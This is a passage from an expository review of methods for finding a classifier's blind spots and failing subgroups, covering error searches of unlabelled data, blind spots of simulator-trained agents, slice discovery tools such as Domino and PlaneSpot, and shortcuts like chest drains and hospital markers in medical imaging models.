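Finding errors among predictions made with 0.66 confidence may show only that the confidence scores are accurate, since about a third of those predictions should be wrong. Maurer and Bennette therefore introduced the ratio of errors found to errors predicted. They adapted it from a medical statistic that compares deaths in a group of patients with the number expected from their initial risk, and Bennette and colleagues later used the same ratio.

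Their search rewards each error by log(1/(1 − *c*)), where *c* is the confidence of the wrong prediction. The reward is 1.0 at 0.65 confidence, 2.3 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99. If the scores are accurate, a person has to check 100 predictions at 0.99 to find one error on average, and the logarithm keeps the search from using all its checks on such rare errors. The search also subtracts the average distance from each case in the pool to the nearest error found, which favors errors spread across the pool. A simple statistical model, refitted after each check, estimates how likely each remaining prediction is to be wrong.

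Maurer and Bennette measured each search by the ratio of errors found to errors predicted. All the searches did about equally well on the two sets of film sentences, where the classifiers were most overconfident just above the 0.65 threshold. The new search usually did best on the Amazon reviews and the photos, where overconfidence was greatest at higher scores. On the photos, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit.

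The reward only partly matches the goal, which may help explain these modest gains. Suppose one group has a confidence of 0.70 and an error rate of 30%, as its scores imply, while another has a confidence of 0.99 and an error rate of 5%, five times the rate its scores imply. Ignoring distance, the expected reward for a check is 0.36 in the first group and only 0.23 in the second. The search can therefore still select checks from the group whose scores are accurate.

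### Photos whose labels change too easily

Bennette and colleagues use a different clue, how much a photo has to be altered before the classifier changes its label. Their method starts from a heavily altered copy that already gets a different label. It then moves the copy towards the original in small random steps, keeping only steps that preserve the new label. They measure the alteration as the average difference in pixel values between the final copy and the original.

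The more confident a prediction is, the more a photo usually has to be altered to change its label, so the researchers fit a curve that gives the typical amount at each level of confidence. A photo's adversarial distance is the amount of alteration it needed minus the typical amount for its confidence level. The person checks the photos with the lowest distances first. For example, the classifier might label a white dog "cat" because of its fur, but associate its dark nose with dogs. A small change to the photo might then be enough to change the label.

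They tested this on three photo classifiers, each with a different cause of error. The cat and dog classifier had seen no black cats in training. The second had learned to tell men from women in colour photos, but the test photos were grey. The third had trained for too long on photos of footwear. The researchers ran each search 1,000 times on random pools of 2,000 photos, with 50 checks per run.

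On the cats and dogs, the first 20 checks chosen by adversarial distance found four times as many errors as the confidence scores predicted, and the full 50 found more than twice as many. The other searches found about as many as predicted. Adversarial distance also had the highest ratio of errors found to errors predicted on the other two datasets. It found fewer errors in total than the coverage search or checks of the least confident predictions, because it chose photos with higher scores. But it found more errors than random checks of predictions with similar confidence, so it provides information that the score doesn't.

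Its success rate fell as the checks continued, and the ranking requires running the classifier many times on altered copies of every photo. The ranking also depends on the classifier having learned some of the right features. In the berry example, the classifier uses only colour, so a red oval berry needs as much alteration as a red round one and gets no priority over it.

The same experiment is relevant to Bansal and Weld's worry about tight clusters. Bennette and colleagues found that all the searches, including the bandit, spread their checks about equally widely over the pool. But they measured the spread of the photos checked, not of the errors found. A search could check photos throughout the pool and still find only one kind of error, so this result does not rule out the problem with the tabbies.

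### Comparing image features with people's captions

In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, Han, Dong and Demartini (2021) look for photos that people and a network would group differently. They trained a classifier on about 1,000 photos of birds, zebras and trains. The test photos also showed airplanes, giraffes and clocks, so the classifier was bound to mislabel all of those.

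For each confident prediction, the method lists the 100 test photos with the most similar network features and the 100 with the most similar captions. Five people had captioned each photo. If an airplane's features resemble those of birds but its captions resemble those of other airplanes, the two lists will share few photos. The method picks the 100 photos whose lists overlap least, adds them to the training data with labels taken from their captions, retrains the classifier and repeats the process with a refilled test set.

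Accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.82 by the tenth round. When the researchers added only photos from the three missing classes, accuracy reached 0.83 by the fifth round, but this requires knowing which classes are missing. Retraining also lowered the confidence of the remaining errors. At the start, wrong predictions on the missing classes had an average confidence of 0.785, compared with 0.678 for those on familiar classes. This gap later disappeared, so a deferral threshold could catch more of the remaining errors.

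The evidence that the method chooses photos well is weaker. Of the first 100 it picked, 55 came from the missing classes, which made up 51% of the test photos. It found more confident errors than the bandit and coverage searches, but with up to 500 added photos, the coverage search's choices improved the classifier more on the missing classes. The comparison also leaves out most of the human work. People had to caption all 1,000 test photos before the method could choose 100, and a caption that mentions an airplane already shows that the label "bird" is wrong.

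### Agents trained in simulators

An agent that learned to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles may not distinguish an ambulance from any other large white vehicle, and so may keep driving when it should pull over. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) define a blind spot as a situation, as the agent perceives it, where the agent's action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to it. More practice in the simulator cannot help, and teaching the agent to pull over for every large white vehicle would also be wrong, so the researchers train a separate model to predict when the agent should ask for help.

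The training labels come from a person's corrections or demonstrations. With corrections, the person watches the agent and interrupts when it does something unacceptable. With demonstrations, the person performs the task while the agent records where it would have acted differently. A different action is not necessarily a bad one, so demonstrations can raise false alarms. With either method, one unacceptable action is enough to prove that a situation is a blind spot, so even many acceptable actions cannot prove that it is safe, because the next white vehicle might be an ambulance.

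The method estimates how often the labels are wrong, combines the labels for each situation, and trains a classifier to predict blind spots in situations the person never saw. The agent asks for help when the classifier's score exceeds a threshold, so the decision depends on what the classifier learned from real-world feedback rather than on the agent's confidence in its own action.

One test used a version of the game *Flappy Bird*, in which the agent steers a bird between pipes. The agent had learned to fly high. In the version representing the real world, some pipes were copper, and flying high near them lost the agent 100 points, but it could not perceive what a pipe was made of. Another program stood in for the person. The table shows the results when this program objected only to the more serious mistakes.

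| How the agent learned when to ask | Reward | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, with a review of each differing action | −373 | 5% |
| Demonstrations alone | −186 | 23% |
| Corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Always asks | 13 | 100% |

Corrections closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking. Reviewed demonstrations did worse than never asking, because an expert who flies low near copper pipes never shows what happens higher up. The reviewer accepted the agent's early deviations as harmless, so the agent flew on into the dangerous region without asking. Without the review, the agent treated every deviation as a warning and asked sooner.

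In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020), Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues found that demonstrations by an imperfect expert could work better, since they cover more varied situations. Adding a few corrections to the demonstrations also helped. All these tests used simple games, so they do not show how much feedback a real vehicle would need.

### Missing features and mistaken people

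All these searches work only if errors cluster in features that the search records, even if the classifier ignores those features. Suppose a pool has 450 red round berries, 450 green oval ones and 100 red oval ones. The red oval ones are all poisonous, but the classifier predicts that they are safe. If the search records both colour and shape, the red oval berries can form their own group, and every check in that group reveals an error. If it records only colour, it can't separate them from the red round ones. Each check of a red berry then has about an 18% chance of revealing an error, and finding one doesn't help the search choose which red berry to check next.

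The agents face the same limit. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive, such as a vehicle's size or colour. If ambulances and delivery vans look identical to the agent, it has to ask about all of them or none. Similarly, no search can find the problem in a pool that contains no red oval berries.

Most of these methods also assume that the person checking is right. When errors are rare, even occasional mistakes by the checker matter. Suppose a classifier with two labels is wrong on 1% of its confident predictions, and the person gives the wrong label 2% of the time. In 1,000 random checks of those predictions, the person will report about 10 real errors and 20 false ones. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest having several people label each case, which helps if they make different mistakes, but not if they all lack the same knowledge,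 such as that red oval berries are poisonous.

*Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) allows for the person to have blind spots too. In its example, the person recognises ambulances but is uncomfortable driving among large trucks, which the agent does well. The method uses demonstrations to identify features that the person relies on and the agent ignores. When the person and the agent act differently, the method records a possible blind spot for the agent if such a feature is present, and otherwise treats the difference as a random mistake by the person.

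To find the person's blind spots, the method predicts what the person would do in the simulator and looks for actions much worse than the agent's. Control can then pass to whichever is less likely to make a dangerous mistake. In two simulated tasks, this avoided dangerous errors. But the method assumes the agent acts optimally in every situation the simulator covers. If the simulator misrepresents how trucks behave, the method may record the person's correct action as a blind spot and leave the agent in control.

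## Grouping a model's errors to find failing subgroups

When predictions are unlabelled, finding each error takes a person's time. But a developer often has a labelled validation set, held back from training, in which all the errors are already visible. The hard part is seeing what they have in common. If a classifier misclassifies 400 of 5,000 validation X-ray films, the errors may be scattered, or most may come from one portable scanner whose use nobody recorded.

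Slice discovery methods look for groups of inputs, called slices, that share a feature a person could describe and on which a model has a high error rate. Like searches of unlabelled pools, they can find only failures that the data contains.

### How Domino forms and names groups

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) works in three steps. It first embeds the inputs, turning each one into a list of numbers. For photographs it uses CLIP, which gives an image and a matching caption similar lists. For chest X-rays and brain recordings, it uses similar models trained on medical reports.

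The second step fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups. Each group has a typical region of the embedding space, a probability for each true label and a probability for each prediction. The fit between an image and group *j* is

*P*(*j*) · *P*(embedding | *j*) · *P*(label | *j*)^*γ* · *P*(prediction | *j*)^*γ*

where *P*(*j*) is the group's share of the data. The algorithm alternates between assigning images to groups and adjusting the groups to suit their members. A larger *γ* makes it group images more by the type of error and less by appearance.

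Suppose a bird classifier labels a photo of an empty sky "bird". Two groups are equally common, and the classifier predicts "bird" for 95% of the photos in each. Birds appear in 95% of the photos in group A and 5% of those in group B. The photo's embedding fits group A twice as well as group B. With *γ* = 0, the photo has a one in three chance of belonging to B. With *γ* = 1, the chance is about 90%, because the photo's true label, "no bird", is 19 times as common in B as in A.

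The third step names each group. Domino averages the embeddings of the group's members and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, which leaves what distinguishes the group from that class. It then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the closest match.

### How Spotlight and PlaneSpot differ

Domino sorts the whole validation set into groups. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) instead searches the feature space of the tested model's last hidden layer for one high-loss region at a time. It gives an input at distance *d* from the region's centre a weight of max(1 − *τd*², 0), then adjusts the centre and *τ* to maximise the weighted average loss. The loss is largest for confident errors. A minimum total weight, typically 2% of the images, stops the region from shrinking to a few extreme cases. After finding a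 region, the method discounts the losses inside it and searches again.

On Amazon reviews, the first region contained Spanish reviews, which a model trained on English consistently classified as negative. Almost all the individual reviews with the highest losses were mislabelled, so someone reading the worst errors one by one would have missed the pattern. The chest X-ray results were ambiguous, partly because the researchers lacked the radiological knowledge to interpret them.

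*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot, which also starts from the model's own features. PlaneSpot compresses them to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence as a third, and fits a mixture model to group the images. It ranks the groups by error rate times number of errors, so a group with 10 errors in 20 images scores 5 and one with 30 errors in 300 scores 3.

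All three methods can return groups of low-confidence errors, which a deferral threshold would already catch. A developer looking for confident errors could run the methods only on predictions above the threshold.

### Tests with planted blind spots

Nobody has a complete list of the groups a real model fails on, so researchers test a method by creating failing groups and counting how many it finds. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. They made the failing group rare in training, gave it unreliable labels, or made another feature correlate with the label. In some cases they simulated the predictions instead of training a model. Their method, Domino, found 36% of the failing groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

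Plumb and colleagues trained networks to detect squares in simple synthetic images, deliberately mislabelling certain combinations of shape, colour and texture to create blind spots. They counted a blind spot as recovered if the groups with at least 80% of their images inside it together contained at least 80% of its images. They then repeated the test on photographs from COCO, a large public collection, with both thresholds lowered to 50%.

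| Method | Blind spots recovered, synthetic images | Blind spots recovered, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |

Every method did much worse on photographs, despite the easier standard. Recovery also fell when a model had more blind spots, often because a method merged two of them into one group. Most methods were worse at finding blind spots defined by more features, which are also rarer.

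The ranking of methods for finding failing subgroups depends on the benchmark. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) used 886 public test cases from Domino's developers, and the usual order there, from best to worst, was Domino, Spotlight, PlaneSpot. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on four image datasets with known failing groups, including Waterbirds and CelebA. For each known group, it took the best-matching group that a method found and checked that group's ten most likely members. For ordinary networks, between 44% and 75% of Domino's ten were correct, compared with 0% to 25% of Spotlight's. A developer therefore cannot tell from published scores which method will suit a new model, and tuning a method is hard without already knowing the model's blind spots.

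### Whether people draw the right conclusion

A developer still has to look at a group of images and decide what kind of image the model fails on. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this step with 15 computer science students and a network that detects objects in COCO photographs. They did not plant any errors. They took 20 groups of photos from Domino and 20 from PlaneSpot, and made another 20 by randomly sampling the network's errors. Each student saw 12 groups, 20 photos at a time, without knowing how each group was made, and described the kind of photo they thought the network did badly on.

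The researchers then checked each description by collecting up to 40 photos that matched it. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object in general. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photos to check. Domino's descriptions were correct 73% of the time, PlaneSpot's 49% and those from random errors 35%. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

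How well a description fitted the photos shown did not predict whether it was correct. Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photos, 60% were correct, about the same as for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. The methods can cause this problem because they select errors. Suppose a network detects the zebra in 180 of 200 photos of zebras with people. A method that returns the 20 misses produces a coherent group, and anyone who sees it will conclude that people in the picture make the network miss zebras, even though it detects the zebra in 90% of such photos.

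The three students who described each group also often disagreed. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, and each gave a different one for 30%. These percentages are rough because they come from 15 students and one network, but they are a good reason to test any description on new cases before acting on it.

### How often machine-written names hold up

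Having a model describe the groups would save effort. In Domino's own tests on photographs, the planted group's name or a synonym ranked first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of group, and among the top ten phrases in 49% to 57%. These tests favour the method because each group had a simple name.

The descriptions generated for natural errors are odder. *HiBug2* (2025) gives "a photo of setup by banana" as an example. Konforti and colleagues report that Domino's leading explanation for one group of misclassified women was "man", and that another method's was "native". They object that such names come from an outside model with no access to how the classifier reaches its predictions. Their own method uses a classifier that first predicts named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then predicts the label from those. It can therefore report which concept was wrong, but someone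 has to supply the concepts, and it can't name a failure that none of them describes.

That method also shows that the usual description of a failing group can be incomplete. In Waterbirds, one failing group is usually described as "landbirds on water", yet the classifier was right about roughly 80% of them. In one group of misclassified landbirds, it had wrongly predicted the concept "medium size", which belongs to waterbirds about 94% of the time in this dataset. Konforti and colleagues judged the explanations for previously unknown groups only by looking at examples, because they had no right answer to score them against.

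In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) scored how well automatic methods describe groups of errors that language models make on exam questions. The groups were school topics and subjects on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. A score of 5 meant a perfect match, 4 meant an adequate one, and 3 often meant that something important was missing. A method that clusters embeddings never averaged above 3.25. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common worked better, but its descriptions averaged above 4 on only one of seven sets of errors. Newer models may well do better.

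They also taught 20 people descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses, and 18 became better at predicting when the model would fail. Prediction accuracy rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions to the wrong questions. Everyone saw the same questions before and after the lesson, and there was no control group, so practice may explain part of the gain.

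Some newer methods include a check on the groups they propose. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model proposes ways that an object detector might fail, and a vision-language model looks for image regions that match each proposal, so that the system can test it statistically. Its developers also had experts annotate real failures, so later methods can be evaluated on more than planted errors. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a person confirms whether selected errors belong together. On several groups of misjudged toxic comments, this method achieved competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available group membership labels.

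### When the network's features leave out the difference

Spotlight and PlaneSpot depend on the features the model learned for its own task. If the berry classifier's features record only colour, Spotlight can show that the classifier is sometimes wrong about red berries, but cannot separate the poisonous oval ones from the safe round ones. d'Eon and colleagues acknowledge this problem for models that rely on spurious features, such as a Waterbirds classifier whose features record mostly backgrounds.

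The red oval berries are the only poisonous ones that the classifier calls edible, so sorting by label and prediction alone isolates them, and a person looking at the photos might notice their shape. In Domino's tests, this sorting beat the mixture model when a spurious feature caused the errors. But if the classifier also called some poisonous spotted red berries edible, the sorting would mix the two kinds of error, and the colour features could not separate them.

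An outside embedding such as CLIP may record what the classifier ignores. When Eyuboglu and colleagues tried different embeddings with trained photo classifiers, the classifier's own features did nearly 15 percentage points worse than CLIP's on average. The gap was much smaller for planted spurious features, which makes sense because a classifier has to record a feature to rely on it. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, used this to find a shortcut in a classifier for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Among the X-rays they checked that didn't show the condition, ECG cables appeared in 95% of those from the group where the classifier did worst and 10% of those from the group where it did best. This suggests that the classifier treated cables as a sign of disease.

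Plumb and colleagues planted blind spots with wrong labels, which probably makes the task easier in the same way. A network has to distinguish the mislabelled images from the rest to learn their labels, whereas the berry classifier's training never required it to distinguish oval from round.

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that medical networks learn to ignore differences in how an X-ray was taken or processed, even when those differences cause errors. They therefore group the X-rays without using the network. They use a Fourier transform to separate each X-ray into coarse and fine patterns, then average the strength at each level of detail to get a short profile. They group X-rays whose profiles have a similar shape, regardless of overall strength, and pool all groups of fewer than 10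 X-rays as outliers.

They trained classifiers for three conditions on films from Stanford and tested them on three other collections. The table gives the AUROC for all test films, then for the outliers.

| Condition | PadChest | MIMIC-CXR | NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 0.848 / 0.776 | 0.765 / 0.575 | 0.793 / 0.772 |
| Atelectasis | 0.888 / 0.931 | 0.739 / 0.530 | 0.778 / 0.737 |
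| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.920 / 0.956 | 0.787 / 0.660 | 0.835 / 0.645 |

The classifiers did worse on the outliers in seven of the nine tests, and in one of them they did barely better than chance. For pleural effusion in the NIH films, the AUROC dropped to 0.645 on the outliers. The usual subgroup checks would have missed this drop, because splitting the patients by age, sex or the direction of the X-ray beam gave AUROCs between 0.824 and 0.863.

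However, the outliers are unusual films that do not form a coherent group, and neither visible differences nor patient demographics readily explained the results. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) raises a similar concern about medical slice discovery in general, that the groups may be real but mean little to a clinician. On other films from Stanford, the outliers did not stand out. Halimi and colleagues did not run Domino or Spotlight on the same films, so the study does not establish that the network's features would have missed these failures. AUROC measures only ranking, so it does not show how many errors a deferral threshold would have let through.

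A hospital could still send films with unusual profiles to a radiologist, because it can compute a profile without a label or a name for the group. But for two of the three conditions in PadChest, this would have sent radiologists films on which the classifier did better than usual.

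## Which patients medical imaging models miss

A single disease label often covers patients whose images look very different. "Lung cancer", for example, includes solid and faint tumours, both in the centre of the lung and at its edge. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) introduced the term hidden stratification for cases where a labelled class contains unlabelled subgroups on which a model performs very differently. If the model does badly on a small subgroup, its overall score barely changes. They expected this to harm patients disproportionately, because serious forms of a disease tend to be rarer than mild ones.

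They looked for such subgroups by completing the label scheme, auditing errors by eye and clustering.

### Completing the label scheme

In this method, a specialist decides in advance which subgroups matter and labels them in the test set. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied it to a network that detects hip fractures on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital with an AUROC of 0.994.

| Fractures | Number | Share found |
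|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 98.1% |
| Pertrochanteric (below the neck of the thigh bone) | 319 | 99.7% |
| Cervical (through the neck) | 81 | 91.1% |
| Subtle | 38 | 90.0% |

These rates imply that the network missed about 12 fractures. About 7 of them were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of all fractures. The counts are small, but the rates for cervical and subtle fractures were significantly lower than the overall rate.

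A second network was tested on MURA, a public collection of arm and hand X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. Its AUROC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for X-rays with metal implants and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease. The original labels marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, so the network had learned from many mislabelled X-rays. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this weakness would harm patients, since degenerative disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

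This method finds only subgroups that the specialist thought of. New treatments and diseases can also make the list out of date.

### The chest-drain case

In an error audit, a specialist looks through a network's mistakes for a pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). One of the labels in ChestX-ray14 is pneumothorax, in which air leaks between the lung and the chest wall and the lung may collapse. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out.

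Many of the pneumothorax films that the network missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. A radiologist then checked every pneumothorax film in the test set and found drains in 80% of them. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain, 0.77 for cases without one and 0.87 overall. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. A hospital or regulator would not have seen this from the overall figure alone, because it mainly measured how well the network recognised patients whom doctors had already treated.

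An audit like this depends on the specialist noticing the pattern, and a rare subgroup may produce too few errors to stand out. Clustering relies less on the specialist. It groups the films of one class by the network's internal features and compares the groups' error rates, as later slice discovery methods do in more elaborate ways. Among the pneumothorax films, 84% in the low-error group had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error group. On the limb films, clustering did not separate out those showing implants or those showing degenerative disease.

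### How far wrong labels could explain the gap

Software produced the ChestX-ray14 labels by searching the written reports for keywords. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) compared a sample of the labels with the films. Of 50 films labelled pneumothorax, 90% plausibly showed one, but only 60% of those without a chest drain did.

This could account for the whole gap in AUROC. Suppose 40% of the supposed cases without drains are really free of pneumothorax, and the network scores them like any other such film. It then ranks each of them above a random film without pneumothorax half the time. A network with a true AUROC of 0.95 on drainless cases would appear to have

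0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

which is the reported figure. The 60% comes from the few drainless films in a sample of 50, so it is very rough. But the difference between 0.94 and 0.77 does not by itself prove that the network relied on drains.

The share of pneumothorax films with drains is also uncertain. If every comparison used the same films without pneumothorax, the overall AUROC should be the weighted average of the two subgroup AUROCs. With 80% drains, that average is 0.91, but the reported figure is 0.87. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) used the standard test set, in which 63% of the pneumothorax films had drains, according to later labels by non-experts. That share would give 0.88, much closer to the reported figure, and would mean that untreated patients made up more than a third of the cases.

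### Hospitals and scanners as clues

Several audits from 2018 to 2020 traced a shortcut to how hospitals produce and collect X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) trained a network on X-rays from NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The pneumonia label applied to 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH X-rays.

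The network's AUROC was 0.931 on new films from both hospitals combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on NIH films alone. The combined figure is higher because it includes comparisons between a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and a network can get these right by recognising the hospital. Ranking the films by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. The network's AUROC on films from Indiana was 0.815, though only 39 of those films showed pneumonia.

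A network trained to recognise which hospital a film came from was right on more than 99.9% of films from both hospitals. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the picture helped, but most regions of a film were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network separated Mount Sinai's emergency films from its ward films without error. The researchers noticed only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different makers, and that the hospital stored the emergency films with black and white reversed.

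Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied the share of cases from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
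| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospital revealed about the diagnosis, the better the network looked at home and the worse it tended to do in Indiana.

Hip X-rays contain similar clues. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) showed that networks could identify the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00, and could often predict whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority. The fracture network had an AUROC of 0.78. Testing it on fracture patients and controls matched by age and sex lowered the AUROC only to 0.76. Also matching them by weight, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67, and adding hospital variables such as scanner and department lowered it to 0.52, which is indistinguishable from chance.

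The Adelaide hip network kept an AUROC of 0.99 when the test was repeated on it, although fewer variables were available for matching. The same network missed a disproportionate number of cervical fractures, so a network can pass a test for known shortcuts and still perform poorly on a subgroup.

### COVID-19 films and tests at other hospitals

During the pandemic, several groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive films from one source and negative films from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector with 408 positive films, mostly from publications and websites, and negatives from the NIH films. It lost half its predictive performance on films from other hospitals.

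The researchers then altered individual films. Replacing the left/right marker with one in the style of the positive films raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, as did moving the shoulders to the top edge of the picture. Training on positive and negative films from a single Spanish region did not solve the problem, since that detector also did badly on films from elsewhere.

Even a good result at another hospital does not rule out a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam equally well in unfamiliar collections. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a detector that relies on sex will appear to generalise.

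A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, tested COVID-19 X-ray collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative cases. It found both in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, such as the markers.

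### Removing the part that matters

Another way to look for shortcuts is to hide the part of the image a doctor would need. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained networks to detect five conditions from whole images, images with the lungs blacked out and images showing only the lungs.

Networks trained on films with a rectangle covering the lungs still had an AUROC of at least 0.74 for every condition. A model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the type of view scored between 0.60 and 0.77. Networks trained on whole films did better on films without lungs than on films with only lungs. A radiology resident identified the condition in 2 of 35 cases with the lungs removed, and one of those was an enlarged heart that was still visible. Other real signs, such as fluid at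 the edge of the lung, may also have remained, but the resident's result suggests there were few.

In the same test on photographs of the eye, networks seemed to detect glaucoma without relying on a shortcut. Glaucoma damages the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks given only the disc had an AUROC of 0.78, while those given images with the disc hidden were close to chance.

Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the proportions of the disc, and its overall size is not a sign of disease. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma pictures only, the AUROC of the disc-only network rose to 1.00. The network had apparently learned to treat a large disc as a sign of glaucoma, although the enlarged area also showed a little more surrounding tissue, which may have contributed to the rise. Highlighting the pixels that influenced a prediction would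 not have exposed the problem, because the network was relying on the correct part of the image. It would misdiagnose healthy people with large discs and glaucoma patients with small ones. Since disc size varies between populations, some groups could be misdiagnosed much more often than others.

### Newer models

Larger models trained on chest X-rays and their written reports still show the chest-drain pattern. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six such models in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*. Five scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher at detecting pneumothorax when a drain was present, on a precision-based measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sixth had done no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax in another dataset.

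Pedersen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal features of MedCLIP, one of the six. The AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This gap is far smaller than the one from 2019, but the two are hard to compare because Pedersen and colleagues also divided the films without pneumothorax by whether they showed a drain. A model gains nothing by detecting drains when every film in a group has one, so the smaller gap does not show that MedCLIP ignores them.

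Software had produced the drain labels for the films without pneumothorax. The researchers looked at five films and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain". *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) also used software to label drains. The software had an AUROC of 0.84 on a test of 60 films, and the study kept only the films with the most extreme scores. This removes doubtful labels, but it keeps films where the software missed a drain with high confidence.

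False alarms provide evidence of this shortcut that does not depend on the doubtful drainless cases. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), AI coding agents built a pneumothorax detector. Before they corrected for drains, 40% of the false alarms came from films with drains, compared with an expected 16% if drains played no role. The correction removed most of this excess, lowering the share to 19%. On films without drains, the corrected model still missed 32% of pneumothoraces, and it correctly cleared 85% of films without the condition.

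*SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) searched the internal features of seven newer image models for information about patients' sex, age and race. Three of its 13 detection methods always raised an alarm, even on artificial data with no shortcut. Of the other ten, three to five detected sex in each model. A model can record a patient's sex without using it in a diagnosis, so this result is a reason to compare error rates between the sexes but doesn't show that they differ.

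### Products in clinical use

The University of Tokyo Hospital has used CXR-AID, Fujifilm's commercial product, since April 2023. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) checked it against CT scans, avoiding the errors in labels taken from reports. They studied emergency and intensive-care patients lying on their backs, and counted each side of the chest separately.

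The software found 61% of 114 pneumothoraces, after adjusting for patients who contributed more than one. It showed no sign of the drain shortcut, since chest tubes were present in 45% of the cases it found and 42% of those it missed. It found 97.4% of pneumothoraces deeper than 35 mm but 44.9% of smaller ones, which doctors can often observe without inserting a drain. The cases it missed were therefore mostly less urgent, the reverse of the 2019 result. It also did worse when the patient was rotated or the air lay in the lower part of the chest.

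Specialists reading similar films without the software found 65.6% of pneumothoraces. Many of the software's misses may therefore not be failures to defer to a specialist, because the specialist would have missed them too.

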